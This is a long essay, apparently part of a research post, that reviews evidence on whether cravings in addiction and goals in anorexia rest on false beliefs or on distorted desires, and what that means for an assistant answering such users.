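Forecasts do not always adjust so quickly. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine gave rats an aversion to sugar water they had previously worked for. The rats kept pressing the lever for it until they tasted it again and found that they disliked it. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the apparent conflict between the two results. Zhang and colleagues think that different systems produced them. In their account, lever pressing depended on a remembered goal, whose value changed only when the rats tasted the sugar water again, whereas the pull of a cue changes immediately with the state of the body. If human brains work similarly, a person's forecast could change without her craving changing, and vice versa.

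### Wanting what hurts

The clearest animal evidence for the second gap comes from rats that sought out electric shocks. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which rats encountered a rod that gave mildly painful shocks while the experimenters used light to stimulate the amygdala, a brain region connected to the wanting system. Ordinary rats avoid the rod after one or two shocks. The stimulated rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. The stimulation did not increase liking, and the shocks remained unpleasant.

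The rats probably did not mispredict the shock, because they had felt it many times and nothing had disguised it. But stimulating the amygdala with light is not the same as taking a drug. Robinson and Berridge say only that, in a few extreme cases of addiction, people may want something they do not like at all.

*Separating desire from prediction of outcome value* (Berridge, 2023) argues that desiring an outcome is distinct from predicting that it will be good, and that the two have different brain mechanisms. They usually match so closely that some researchers define desire as the prediction itself. But because they are distinct, incentive salience can make someone desire an outcome that she remembers as bad and predicts will be bad again. She could therefore want a drug without being mistaken about what it will do to her.

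### The multiplier

Zhang and colleagues turned the theory into a formula. It builds on an idea of the psychologist Frederick Toates, which *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* explains with the example of hunger. The sight of food attracts a hungry person much more than a full one, even though both know equally well how it tastes. So the pull of a cue depends on what someone has learned about the reward and on the state she is in when she meets the cue. In the version for drugs, the wanting that a cue triggers is

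$$W_t = \kappa r_t + \gamma V_{t+1},$$

where $r_t$ is the learned value of the reward that the cue immediately announces, $V_{t+1}$ is the value of whatever comes after that, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts it for being later. The multiplier $\kappa$ stands for the person's state. It is 1 in the state in which she learned about the reward, lower if she has had enough, and higher if she is hungry, has taken a stimulant or has become sensitized. Each kind of reward has its own multiplier, so a sensitized drug user mainly wants drugs.

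Suppose a former user meets an old friend who has the drug. She expects a pleasure of 2 from using it, its learned value is also 2, and the actual pleasure would be 2. The harm to her would be 6, so by her own reckoning using is a bad idea, since $2 - 6 = -4$. But if her multiplier is 5 and the other values stay the same, her wanting is $5 \times 2 = 10$, which exceeds the harm. She wants the drug as much as the person in the earlier example who wrongly expected a pleasure of 10.

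| | Mistaken forecast | Amplified wanting |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast liking | 10 | 2 |
| Actual liking | 2 | 2 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 5 |
| Wanting | 10 | 10 |
| Wanting once she knows the pleasure will be 2 | 2 | 10 |

The two women might send an assistant the same request. If the assistant told the first woman that the pleasure will be 2, her wanting would fall below the cost. The second woman has no false belief to correct, so she would agree with everything the assistant said and her wanting would stay at 10.

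A person could also have both problems. With a learned value of 4 and a multiplier of 2.5, her wanting would again be 10, and lowering the learned value to 2 would reduce it to 5, below the cost. This would support the rule, but it assumes that correcting her changes the learned value. Zhang and colleagues keep the value stored from past experience separate from what a person consciously predicts, so she might accept the correction and still crave the drug as much as before.

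The formula also explains why wanting can rise sharply as the drug gets closer. Suppose one cue reliably leads to a second, which leads directly to a reward of 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 5$, wanting is only $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ at the first cue, because no reward follows it directly, but $5 \times 2 = 10$ at the second. Zhang and colleagues tested this with rats and sugar. Normally, neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that carries signals about reward, responded most to the first cue, which gave the earliest notice of sugar. In rats that were sensitized or had just received amphetamine, the response shifted towards the second cue the first time they heard it in that state. The researchers acknowledge that this supports their theory only if the first cue is in fact more predictive and the second more wanted.

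Multiplication cannot explain the salt study, however. If the salt cue has a value of $-1.3$, multiplying it by $\kappa = 5$ gives $-6.5$, and the rats should have fled from the lever. For such cases Zhang and colleagues add $\log\kappa$ instead, which gives about $-1.3 + 1.6 = 0.3$. This fits the result, but they chose between the two formulas according to whether the value changed sign, so the model describes the salt result more than it predicts it. They call the model an incremental step towards a better one.

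### A desire for the drug itself

Holton and Berridge explain why a brain might form wants without relying on beliefs. An animal that eats many kinds of food has to find out which ones are good for it. It could form beliefs about each food and then want the good ones as a means to nourishment or pleasure. Alternatively, its brain could strengthen its desire for a food whenever that food did it good. The second method may be simpler and in some ways more robust, and Holton and Berridge think human brains use something like it.

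On their account, dopamine is the signal that strengthens the desire, and the brain attaches the desire to whatever the animal is consuming when the signal arrives. An addictive drug boosts the signal chemically, so the brain forms a powerful desire for the drug even if the drug has done little or no good. The places and equipment associated with the drug come to trigger that desire.

Holton and Berridge call an addict's desire for a drug intrinsic, meaning that the person wants the drug for itself rather than as a way to get pleasure. Someone who wants to see St Petersburg will lose interest if she decides that Moscow would be the better trip. A craving usually persists after such a change of mind, because it never rested on a belief that the drug would be good. Holton and Berridge mention smokers who would rather puff on nicotine-free cigarettes than receive nicotine through a vein. This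 suggests they want smoking itself more than its effect on the brain, although they may also just enjoy the puffing.

The disagreement with the learning accounts is hard to settle with mathematics. On those accounts, dopamine signals a reward prediction error, which updates a forecast. Holton and Berridge can use the same formula but interpret the stored number as the strength of a desire. A forecast of 10 is false if the drug gives a reward of 2, but a desire of strength 10 isn't false, whatever the drug gives. To find out which the number represents, researchers have to check whether people's expectations rise with their wanting.

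Hume thought that a desire could be unreasonable only because of a belief that accompanied it. Holton and Berridge disagree. They regard a drug craving as an irrational intrinsic desire because it comes from a malfunction in a normally rational system. An assistant may tell a user that her craving comes from such a malfunction, but the craving did not depend on her believing otherwise.

A craving is also not always a goal. Many people crave a drug while wishing they didn't, and they may ask an assistant for help resisting it. Holton and Berridge place cravings somewhere between desires and intentions, because a craving leads to action unless the person stops it. Robinson and Berridge add that an intense craving distorts a person's choice rather than forcing her to act against it, so she may resist many times and then choose to use. If she asks for help using the drug at that point, using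 has become her goal, at least for now, and it may be a distorted end.

### What people report

The evidence from people is harder to interpret, because many of the studies measured how much participants wanted and liked something but not how much they expected to like it. Some of the most striking results involve very small doses. Robinson and Berridge describe a 1991 study by Lamb and colleagues in which opioid users worked for a dose of morphine so low that they said it had no effect and must be a placebo. They did not work for a real placebo. Fischman found much the same with cocaine. Users pressed a button for a tiny dose more often than one for salt water, while insisting that both were worthless and that they chose them equally often.

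These participants apparently expected no pleasure, so this looks like the second gap. But they may have felt a pleasure too faint to notice or report. The studies also provide little evidence about stated goals, because participants who did not know they preferred the drug were unlikely to have asked anyone to help them get it. They falsely believed that the drug was a placebo, but correcting this belief would probably not have made them want the drug less.

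Experiments that change dopamine levels fit the theory too. In studies by Leyton and others, suppressing dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they liked them. Conversely, up to 45% of people with Parkinson's disease who take medicines that stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, for instance to gamble, shop or binge on food. Other patients take far more of their dopamine medicine than prescribed, and some visit several neurologists to get it, although they do not necessarily like it more than other patients do.

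Both findings separate wanting from liking, but neither clearly separates wanting from forecasts of enjoyment. If a medicine makes each bet register as better than expected, a patient could come to overrate gambling and want to gamble as a result. A ten-year study of drinkers by King and colleagues has the same problem. Those who developed an alcohol disorder came to want alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Robinson and Berridge cite *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"* (File, Bőthe and colleagues, 2022) for a similar finding. But the same pattern would appear if drinkers' forecasts of enjoyment rose with every drink. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to ask drinkers shortly before a drink how much they expected to enjoy it.

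Two other kinds of evidence come closer to showing wanting that does not depend on belief. *"Wanting" versus "needing" related value* reports that pictures of cigarettes or M&M's lead people to consume more even after they have had their fill. Someone who has just eaten all the chocolate she wanted presumably does not expect to enjoy the next piece much. *Liking versus Wanting* describes older experiments in which people could press a button to stimulate their own brains near the striatum, a region involved in reward. They pressed it almost continually, but showed little sign of enjoyment and mostly reported an urge to press it again.

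Critics think wanting and liking are more closely connected than all this suggests. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats them as two aspects of one reward system. Given a 50% chance of juice worth 1, the motivation beforehand is 0.5 and the pleasure on receiving it is 1. The numbers differ only because the first is a forecast that allows for the chance of getting nothing. If wanting always followed this rule, a forecast of 2 could never produce a wanting of 10. But the paper says only that this is normally the case, and Berridge agrees that wanting and liking usually occur together. The disagreement is about how often they separate, and whether they do so in addiction.

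Recent brain imaging has not resolved this dispute. Sambuco and Versace (2026), in *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals*, showed people erotic, gruesome and food photographs, and some of the food photographs signaled that juice was coming. The nucleus accumbens, a central part of the wanting system, responded most to the photographs that predicted juice. This suggests that the system responds to predicted rewards. But incentive sensitization theory also holds that a cue must predict a reward before it can trigger wanting, so both sides can accept the result.

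Even cravings respond to some beliefs. Robinson and Berridge cite a study in which flight attendants who smoked typically did not crave cigarettes during a long flight, presumably because they knew they could not smoke, but began to crave them as landing approached. So craving can depend on whether the drug seems available without depending on how good the person thinks it will be.

Researchers also dispute whether the theory applies to opioids, which matters because heroin is one of the standard examples of addiction. Some argue that people can use and become addicted to opioids without the dopamine system that the theory relies on. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue that the theory can explain opioid addiction, but admit that this is controversial. In their earlier review, they noted that cues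 for heroin and fentanyl activate dopamine neurons in rats, and that heroin cues strongly activate the related circuits in people who use heroin.

The second gap probably exists in some people with an addiction, but nobody has shown how common it is. The rat experiments support it well, though Berridge took part in most of them, and it fits what some people say about relapsing.

### What an assistant could still correct

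Amplified wanting may lead a person to form a false belief. She notices how badly she wants the drug and concludes that she must enjoy it very much, a natural inference because strong wanting usually goes with strong liking. In the worked example, she would take her wanting of 10 as evidence for a pleasure of 10 and give up her accurate forecast of 2. Under the wide reading, an assistant may tell her that sensitization can increase craving without increasing pleasure, so the strength of a craving is poor evidence of how much she will enjoy the drug.

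The assistant should not tell a user that she won't enjoy the drug. The drinkers in King's study still liked alcohol after they had developed a disorder, and Robinson and Berridge stress that their theory never required liking to decline. A user who still enjoys her drug would know the warning was false and might stop trusting the assistant.

Correcting the inference would remove one reason for using, but the craving would remain. Reducing the craving may require something other than information, such as a medicine. The correction could still help if, as Holton and Berridge think, beliefs affect how hard people try to resist. Someone who sees a craving as a sign of great pleasure has less reason to resist it than someone who sees it as an effect of past drug use.

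Like the idea that addiction is a brain disease, this explanation could discourage a user. Holton and Berridge warn that people who think their addiction is outside their control are less motivated to control it. An assistant would therefore need to add the fact that people can often resist even strong cravings.

### Whether eating disorders work the same way

Robinson and Berridge developed the theory for drugs, but they now think some people become sensitized without taking drugs. Food cues capture the attention of people with obesity who binge, and may provoke strong responses in their brains' wanting systems. Some of them may therefore want food much more than they expect to enjoy it. This evidence comes mostly from brain imaging, which cannot show how much people expected to enjoy the food.

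Sensitized wanting looks like a poor explanation of anorexia. A patient's wish to be thin can last for years and organise her whole life, whereas sensitized wanting comes and goes with cues. Starvation also tends to make people want food more. Robinson and Berridge describe starving people who dream of food and can hardly take their eyes off it. If that happens in anorexia, the wanting system drives the patient to eat, contrary to her goal. Robinson and Berridge do suggest that whatever made the rats seek out shocks might help explain self-harm and obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people compulsively pursue things that give no pleasure. Someone could propose the same explanation for self-starvation, but for now fear and changed values explain more of what patients with anorexia say about themselves.

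## What happens to the goal when the belief is corrected

A good way to test whether a false belief sustains a person's goal is to correct the belief and see whether the goal changes. What people say about their goals cannot show this.

A goal based on a factual mistake should weaken once the person stops believing whatever made it seem worth pursuing, whereas a distorted end should survive the correction. A distorted end might still weaken under a treatment that gives the person no new facts, such as a medicine that reduces craving.

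Write $\Delta B$ for how far a treatment changes the false belief and $\Delta G$ for how far it changes the goal. In the simplest case,

$$\Delta G = b\,\Delta B + c,$$

where $b$ is how much the goal depends on the belief and $c$ is everything else the treatment does to the goal. The false-belief view says that $b$ is large, and the distorted-end view says that it is close to zero. To estimate $b$, researchers have to change the belief, measure the goal, and compare the result with a group for whom $c$ is the same. Few trials have done all three.

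A goal can also survive correction without being a distorted end, because another false belief may be supporting it. A woman who accepts that she is thin may still expect a single meal to make her fat. The behaviour may also have become a habit. Gadsby mentions a model in which patients begin losing weight because of what they believe and desire, and later continue out of habit. In that case, correcting the belief might work in the first month of the illness but not in the fifth year.

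### Students who expect less from alcohol

Most of the evidence about correcting forecasts comes from students who drink. Psychologists call this kind of correction an expectancy challenge. According to *Relapse Prevention*, an overview of a widely used approach to treating addiction, much of the sociability people attribute to alcohol is a placebo effect, caused by their expecting it. In one version of the challenge, students drink together without knowing whose drinks contain alcohol, and then try to guess. They often guess wrong, and so learn that some of the fun did not come from the alcohol. Other versions use a lecture or a website.

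The latest meta-analysis, published in 2026 by Wang, Yang and Xie, covers eight randomized trials with college students. Immediately after the challenge, students' positive expectations of alcohol were half a standard deviation lower than the comparison groups' ($g = -0.50$). About a month later, they were binge drinking slightly less often than the comparison groups ($g = -0.20$). If binge drinking followed a bell curve, the average student in the challenge group would have binge drunk less often than about 58% of the comparison group. By three to six months there was no significant difference.

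Dividing 0.20 by 0.50 would not give $b$, because the change in expectations had partly worn off after a month. The small effect on drinking may mean that drinking depends only a little on these expectations, or that the expectations moved back toward their earlier level.

Gesualdo and Pinquart's (2021) *Expectancy challenge interventions to reduce alcohol consumption*, a larger meta-analysis, gives the false-belief view more direct support. It combined 23 studies of 4,122 high school and college students, and again found small effects on both beliefs and drinking. Changes in several expectations, including that alcohol relieves tension and gives people courage, explained a significant part of the change in drinking, as one would expect if those expectations were sustaining it. But more intensive programmes also worked better, and they might change beliefs and drinking separately. Students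 who have just heard that alcohol does little for them may also report drinking less than they do.

Correcting students' beliefs about drinking norms has worked less well. Students tend to overestimate how much other students drink (a situational belief), and colleges have tried telling them the true figures. Cochrane's *Social norms interventions are not effective enough on their own* reviewed 70 studies up to July 2015, with 44,958 students. After four months or more, students who had received the figures drank about 7% less per week. The effect on binge drinking was equivalent to reducing the share of binge drinkers from 43.9% to about 41.2%. The reviewers thought these effects were too small to matter in practice and warned that flaws in the studies might have exaggerated them.

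Perhaps the students did not believe the figures, or few of them were drinking to keep up with others. Correcting a belief does little to change a goal that hardly depends on it. The expectancy challenges addressed what students hoped to get from drinking, which may be why these worked somewhat better, at least for a month.

Most of these students probably did not have an addiction. Someone who drinks at parties because she expects it to make her charming has an ordinary goal that depends on that expectation, and the trials suggest that changing the expectation weakens the goal a little. They do not show that the same would happen to someone who craves alcohol but no longer expects to enjoy it.

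There is some observational evidence from people trying to give up a drug. *Relapse prevention for addictive behaviors* describes a study that tracked smokers' expectations daily as they tried to quit. Those who expected less from smoking on the day they quit were more likely to stay abstinent, and lapses tended to come the day after expectations had been higher. After a lapse, expectations fell in the people who avoided a full relapse but not in those who relapsed. Rising expectations may have caused the lapses, but craving can raise both expectations and the chance of smoking. If craving was the cause, lowering expectations would leave it in place.

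Therapists who treat people with drinking problems correct their clients' expectations about alcohol. *Relapse Prevention* describes therapists asking what the client expects from drinking, going through the research, and pointing out that even when the early effects are real and pleasant, the later ones are often unpleasant. Because this is one part of a larger treatment, a client who stops drinking may have been helped by some other part.

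### Training women to call fewer bodies fat

One method for eating disorders changes which bodies a woman regards as fat. Gledhill, Cornelissen and colleagues (2016), in *An interactive training programme to treat body image disturbance*, showed women computer-generated bodies for a fraction of a second each and asked whether each was fat or thin. The 15 bodies formed a series from very thin to large, and the researchers found where each woman switched from "thin" to "fat". Over four days of training, the computer then gave feedback that put the switch two bodies later. If a woman answered "fat" for a body just past her old boundary, she saw a message that it was thin.

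Gledhill and colleagues first tried this with 40 female students who worried a lot about their shape but reported no history of eating disorders. Half received the training, and the other half received feedback that agreed with their existing boundary. The trained students' boundary rose and was still higher two weeks later. Their average score on a standard questionnaire about eating-disorder symptoms, which runs from 0 to 6, fell from 3.09 to 2.64, while the comparison group's hardly changed. However, the trained group started with somewhat lower scores, and its own improvement was only marginally significant ($p = .07$). How far a student's boundary moved also did not predict how much her score improved.

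The researchers then trained 21 women with atypical anorexia, who had most features of the disorder but did not meet its weight criterion, without a comparison group. The boundary moved again and was still higher a month later. Symptom scores did not improve significantly across all 21 women, but they improved among the 18 who completed the training, most in those whose boundary had moved furthest ($r = -.63$). The false-belief view would predict that correlation, but a woman who was already recovering might have changed on both measures for that reason.

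*Effect of cognitive bias modification training on body image dissatisfaction in adolescents* (Glombitza, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-controlled trial with inpatients aged 13 to 17. Twelve had anorexia or atypical anorexia and 17 had depression. Each patient received four days of the training and four days of feedback that confirmed her existing boundary, in random order. The training moved the boundary, and the effect was still there ten days later. The patients' dissatisfaction with their bodies did not improve, and neither did the eating-disorder symptoms of those with anorexia.

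The training appears to have corrected the patients' belief without changing their goal. But the researchers chose the sample size to detect a large shift in the boundary, and 12 patients are far too few to rule out a modest improvement in symptoms. The researchers also suspect that the training came too early, while the patients were still underweight and starvation was impairing their thinking.

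The comparison feedback did harm. In patients with anorexia who received it first, the average boundary dropped from about the sixth body in the series to about the third, and the training that followed barely raised it. Merely confirming these girls' own judgments of which bodies were fat seems to have made their standard stricter. This finding comes from only some of the 12 patients, but it is a reason to be careful about agreeing with a user's description of what counts as fat.

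It is doubtful that any of this counts as correcting a factual belief. *Targeting body image in eating disorders* (2021) explains that the training changes how a patient classifies a body of a given size and does not aim to make her judgements of size more accurate. The feedback also depended on how each woman classified bodies at the start, so the computer could label the same body thin for one woman and fat for another. An assistant that follows the means-end-only rule could not copy this, because it would be presenting a change of standard as the correction of an error. If the training helps, that is evidence that patients benefit from a change in their standards, which the rule does not allow an assistant to make.

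### Changing how large the body feels

Since a patient's own sensations usually outweigh what other people tell her, changing those sensations might work better than arguing with her. Keizer, van Elburg and colleagues (2016) tried this in *A Virtual Reality Full Body Illusion Improves Body Image Disturbance* with 30 patients with anorexia and 29 healthy women. Each woman looked down through virtual-reality goggles and saw a healthy-weight body in place of her own. For 90 seconds, an experimenter brushed her abdomen while she watched a brush touch the virtual abdomen in sync, which tends to make the virtual body feel like one's own.

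Before and after the illusion, each woman laid a piece of string on the floor in a loop that she thought would fit exactly around her body. The researchers asked her to show the size she felt rather than the size she knew herself to be. Patients overestimated the circumference of their abdomen by 60% before the illusion and 49% after, and that of their hips by 40% before and 30% after.

The patients' estimates also improved when the two brushes moved at different times, although this weakened the women's feeling that the virtual body was theirs. Most of the healthy women's estimates shrank too. So simply seeing another body, or repeating the task, might have been enough to change the estimates without the illusion of owning that body. Only nine patients repeated the task later that day, after about two and a half hours on average. Keizer and colleagues measured eating-disorder symptoms only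 before the illusion, so the experiment shows that felt size can change but not what happens to the wish to lose weight.

*Characterizing Body Image Distortion and Bodily Self-Plasticity in Anorexia Nervosa* used a similar illusion but measured something closer to the goal. The researchers made a virtual copy of each woman's body, along with versions 15% thinner and 15% larger. None of the three changed the gap between the body she thought she had and the body she wanted. Patients felt worse after seeing the larger body as their own, while healthy women felt worse after seeing the thinner one. But these 20 patients had judged their size accurately from the start, so the illusion had no mistake to correct.

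Researchers have also tried longer treatments. Keizer, Engel and colleagues (2018), in *Hoop training*, gave 14 patients eight weeks of exercises involving touch and movement alongside their usual treatment. These patients improved more on tests of body image than 12 who received only the usual treatment. Biney, Astbury and colleagues (2020), in *A novel 'practical body image' therapy for adolescent inpatients with anorexia nervosa*, tested a ten-week therapy that included mirror exposure, in which a patient looks at her whole body in a mirror, usually with a therapist's guidance. They randomly assigned 40 girls to intensive treatment with or without this therapy. Among the 31 who finished, those who had the therapy reported less concern about their weight and less avoidance of their bodies, with medium effects.

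Looking in a mirror shows a patient what she looks like, but it also exposes her to a sight she dreads, which may become less frightening over time. The fear model would also predict this. Biney and colleagues' patients also received other body-image exercises, so the mirror may not be what helped them.

A patient's judgement of her size could improve without any change in how she feels about it. Cornelissen (2019) ran an experiment on how seeing other bodies alters judgements of size and concluded that perceived size and attitudes to the body are independent. *Effects of exposure to bodies of different sizes* says its researchers knew of no study testing whether changing perceived size changes behaviour, such as how much a person eats.

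### Expecting to be rejected

The goal of losing weight may depend more on beliefs about what thinness will bring than on beliefs about body size. A girl who thinks others will reject her unless she is thin has a reason to lose weight even if she knows exactly how thin she is.

*Cognitive bias modification training of attention and interpretation* reports trial results close to this forecast. The trial involved 67 adolescents with eating disorders, 94% of them with anorexia. All received their usual treatment, and 37 were also offered nine online sessions that trained them to read ambiguous social situations less negatively. Those who completed at least six sessions came to interpret such situations less negatively than the other patients did, and their eating-disorder symptoms fell more. Both effects were medium-sized.

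This is probably the most encouraging result for the false-belief view in patients, because a forecast and the symptoms improved together. But only 22 of the 37 girls counted as having completed the training, and those who persist with an online programme may be those who would have improved anyway. The training also dealt with rejection in general, and nobody told the girls whether being thinner would make people like them more. A girl who felt less anxious about other people might have eaten more for that reason alone.

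### Changing the goal without new facts

The distorted-end view needs different evidence, from cases where a person's goal changes even though they have learned nothing new. One example may be the urge to gamble that some people with Parkinson's disease develop on their medicine. If one medicine can create a goal this way, another might remove one.

Doctors prescribe naltrexone, which blocks the brain's opioid receptors, to people with drinking problems. Researchers are testing whether GLP-1 drugs, originally developed for diabetes, also reduce drinking. But less drinking on such a medicine would not by itself show that the original goal was free of mistakes. A sedative can calm someone who wrongly believes there is a burglar downstairs, but so could showing them that no one is there. In the equation above, less drinking on the medicine would show that $c$ is not zero, but leave $b$ unknown.

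A medicine may also change what a person expects. If it makes wine less enjoyable, a drinker will learn this after a glass or two, and she should then expect less enjoyment from wine while on the medicine and want it less. To reduce the effect of this learning, researchers could ask her how much she expects to enjoy a drink, and how strongly she wants one, after the medicine takes effect but before she drinks again. If she wants a drink less but expects to enjoy it as much as before, the medicine has acted on wanting directly.

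*Short-term effects of a multidisciplinary inpatient intensive rehabilitation treatment on body image* describes 72 inpatients with anorexia whose unease about their bodies fell as they gained weight during treatment. If they simply wanted to be thin, we would expect gaining weight to make them more uneasy, so something about their goal may have changed. However, the treatment included many activities aimed at body image, and there was no comparison group.

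Patients' beliefs about their bodies also change during weight restoration. *Perceptive Body Image Distortion in Adolescent Anorexia Nervosa* reports that underweight patients overestimated the size of their bodies by about 25 to 40% when they entered hospital. After treatment, their error was smaller for the waist and thigh but not for the arm, and for the waist it no longer differed from that of healthy girls. The treatment included work on body perception, so they may have learned to judge their size better.

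But the error could also shrink because the body grew. Suppose a patient thinks her waist is 30% larger than it is. If her waist then grows by 10% and she gives exactly the same estimate as before, her error falls to

$$\frac{1.30}{1.10} - 1 \approx 18\%.$$

Her belief has not changed, but it is now nearer the truth. To find out whether refeeding changes beliefs, a researcher would have to look at the estimates as well as the errors.

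Leptin, a hormone released by fat tissue, might allow a cleaner test. Its level drops sharply in starvation, and doctors could in principle replace it before a patient gained weight and without telling her anything about her body size. If her wish to lose weight then faded while her beliefs stayed the same, that would be strong evidence for a distorted end. If her beliefs changed too, researchers would need to find out which changed first.

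Other treatments try to alter fear or attention. *Harnessing Immersive Virtual Reality*, a review, describes a study in which patients with anorexia spent four sessions looking at healthy-weight virtual bodies. They showed a trend towards less fear of gaining weight. In another study, a single session trained patients to spread their attention more evenly over their bodies, and their body dissatisfaction fell. They had presumably learned little new about their bodies. But neither study had a comparison group, and attention can change beliefs by changing which evidence a person notices.

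### Patients who are later glad

People sometimes come to want treatment they once refused. For *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010) interviewed 29 young women aged 15 to 26 who had anorexia or had recently had it. Fifteen had at some point lost some freedom to make decisions about treatment, though only two had been under a formal legal order. All 29 thought it right to treat someone against her will to save her life. Many had resisted treatment themselves and were later grateful for it.

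One patient said that a year earlier she would have refused everything and gone on losing weight until she died, and she now hated to think that people might have let her. Tan and colleagues also cite a study by Guarda and colleagues in which some patients hospitalized for eating disorders later changed their views about the coercion they had experienced.

Several of the women thought that the illness had produced a goal and treatment had removed it. They said that accepting a high risk of death was not a patient's true or fixed view. Another said that people in danger have to be brought "to that stage where they want to get better", so in her view the wish to recover comes after treatment.

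But the women had also found out what treatment was like. One said that without it she would not have "got to my target weight and got happy". If she had once been sure that gaining weight would make her miserable, she was wrong, and she learned that by gaining weight. This fits the false-belief view at least as well as the distorted-end view. It also suggests that a patient may have to live through what she fears before her belief changes, and an assistant can only describe that experience to her.

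The women's approval is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Twenty-six of the 29 were still receiving treatment, and someone who depends on her doctors and parents may find it easier to agree with them. Gratitude towards people who meant well can change how a person remembers her refusal. Women who still rejected treatment were probably less likely to be recruited, and those who had died could not be asked. The approval was limited, too, because most of the women thought that formally compelling a patient whose life was not at risk would not lead to a real recovery.

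Some patients with anorexia accepted treatment for reasons that had little to do with their beliefs about food or weight. For many of them, trust in their parents and doctors mattered most. Two agreed to treatment because their anorexia was making their parents unhappy, not because they wanted to recover. Their goal had not been refuted, but their concern for their parents had outweighed it.

### A trial that could decide

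The trials so far show that changing students' forecasts can slightly reduce their drinking for about a month. Nobody has convincingly shown whether correcting a factual belief weakens a symptom-driven goal in patients. Gadsby points out that treatments for eating disorders usually combine several techniques, which makes it hard to tell whether any success came from a change of belief. He adds that many studies find little or no difference between treatments, even when one was not designed for eating disorders.

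A trial planned at the University of Wyoming, *Evaluation of an Expectancy Challenge Intervention for Food and Alcohol Disturbance*, is meant to test whether students who change their beliefs about a kind of disordered eating linked to drinking then do it less, or intend to do it less. This is close to the question of what happens to the goal when the belief is corrected, but the trial will recruit college students, so the question remains open for patients.

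A decisive trial would be easier to run for alcohol than for anorexia. Researchers could recruit people with an alcohol disorder who are still drinking, and ask them by phone to rate how much they expect to enjoy each drink and then how much they enjoyed it. The ratings would identify the people who overestimate their enjoyment. A random half of them would then see their own ratings side by side, while the others would spend the same time on something unrelated. Independently of this, half would receive a medicine that reduces craving and half a placebo.

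If a false forecast sustains the drinking, the people who saw their ratings should lower their forecasts, want alcohol less and drink less, even on the placebo. If the wanting does not depend on the forecast, they should lower their forecasts but keep drinking, while those on the medicine should drink less whatever they expect. If both treatments work, the goal rests partly on a mistake. The researchers would need to measure forecasts both during cravings and when people are calm, test breath or blood rather than rely on memory, and follow everyone for at least six months, since the students' improvement had disappeared by then.

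They would also need many more people than the studies of anorexia have had. A trial needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on students' binge drinking. The eating-disorder trials above had between 12 and 67 patients in total, so most could have missed an effect of this size.

In a trial for anorexia, doctors could not ethically withhold treatment from starving patients, so everyone would receive the usual care and half would also receive the correction. The researchers would choose patients who sincerely believe they are overweight, and would record how large each patient thinks she is, what she wants, and how much she eats. An average could still mislead, because a small improvement might mean that every patient's goal weakened slightly, or that it collapsed in the few patients who had been mistaken and did not change in the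 rest.

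## Telling a false belief from a distorted end

An assistant usually has only one user and a few messages to go on, whereas a trial can compare hundreds of people. It would have to work out from those messages whether the user wants something because she is mistaken about a fact, or would want it anyway. Her behaviour alone cannot settle this, because her choices depend on both what she believes and what she values.

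### Two people who make the same choice

Suppose two people are each deciding whether to use a drug again. Each hopes for a good result, say an evening free of misery, and using will cost each of them 6 in harm. Person A thinks the good result has a probability of 0.9 and gives it a value of 10. Person B thinks it has a probability of 0.4 and gives it a value of 22.5. Both expect the same benefit,

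$$0.9 \times 10 = 0.4 \times 22.5 = 9,$$

which exceeds the cost, so both use.

The actual probability is 0.4. If an assistant tells A and B this and they believe it, A now expects a benefit of 4 against a downside of 6, and stops. B already knew the probability, so she still expects a benefit of 9 and goes ahead. Only A's goal depended on a false belief. B's goal is a distorted end if a disorder made her value the result at 22.5.

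People with different beliefs and values would make this choice too. If $p$ is the probability someone assigns to the result and $v$ is the value she gives it, every pair with $pv = 9$ fits her choice equally well, so an observer can attribute any probability to her if he also attributes the value $v = 9/p$.

Watching the two people for longer may not help tell them apart. If the cost rises, both stop when it passes 9. If something halves the chance of a good result and both halve their estimates, both expect 4.5 and stop. But learning that the true probability is 0.4 separates them, because only A believed otherwise.

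Economists and computer scientists both try to infer what people want from what they do, a task computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the same behaviour can fit different combinations of beliefs and values, so researchers usually assume one to work out the other. For example, one team assumed that professional tennis players only want to win the game when they serve, and inferred what they believe about where to serve. Economists more often assume that people's beliefs are correct and infer their values.

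If an assistant assumes that a drinker's beliefs are correct, all her mistakes will look like a taste for drink, and if it assumes that she values what healthy people value, all her unusual choices will look like mistakes. Neither assumption is safe when symptoms drive a person's goals. Rawat and Rust add that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can reveal her values, but the observer would also have to know what she believes about each environment.

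### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Perhaps the observer should choose the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this does not work. They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which describes what she values, and a planner $P$, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all her false beliefs, biases and lapses. If $\pi$ is her behaviour in every situation, then

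$$P(R) = \pi.$$

The observer sees $\pi$ and wants to know $R$.

Their argument starts by showing that, without assumptions about the planner, observing a person's behaviour $\pi$ rules out no values $R$, because one can define a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever values it receives. An AI that guesses the person's values could do great harm. Whatever the AI does, there are values the person might have under which its behaviour would be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

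Next they consider simplicity, which they measure by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the values. Some absurd explanations are about as short as any other. A woman who is starving herself, for example, might want nothing and just happen to behave this way. She might want to do exactly what she does. Or she might want to avoid everything she does and always choose the option she considers worst. Each explanation needs little more than a description of her behaviour.

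Finally, they argue that an explanation people would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify which of her tendencies are biases and how strong each one is. People disagree about this. In one study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other choice.

This last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. A true account of someone's values and errors would be complicated, but it might still be the shortest way to describe their behaviour, just as the laws of physics may be the shortest way to describe many events.

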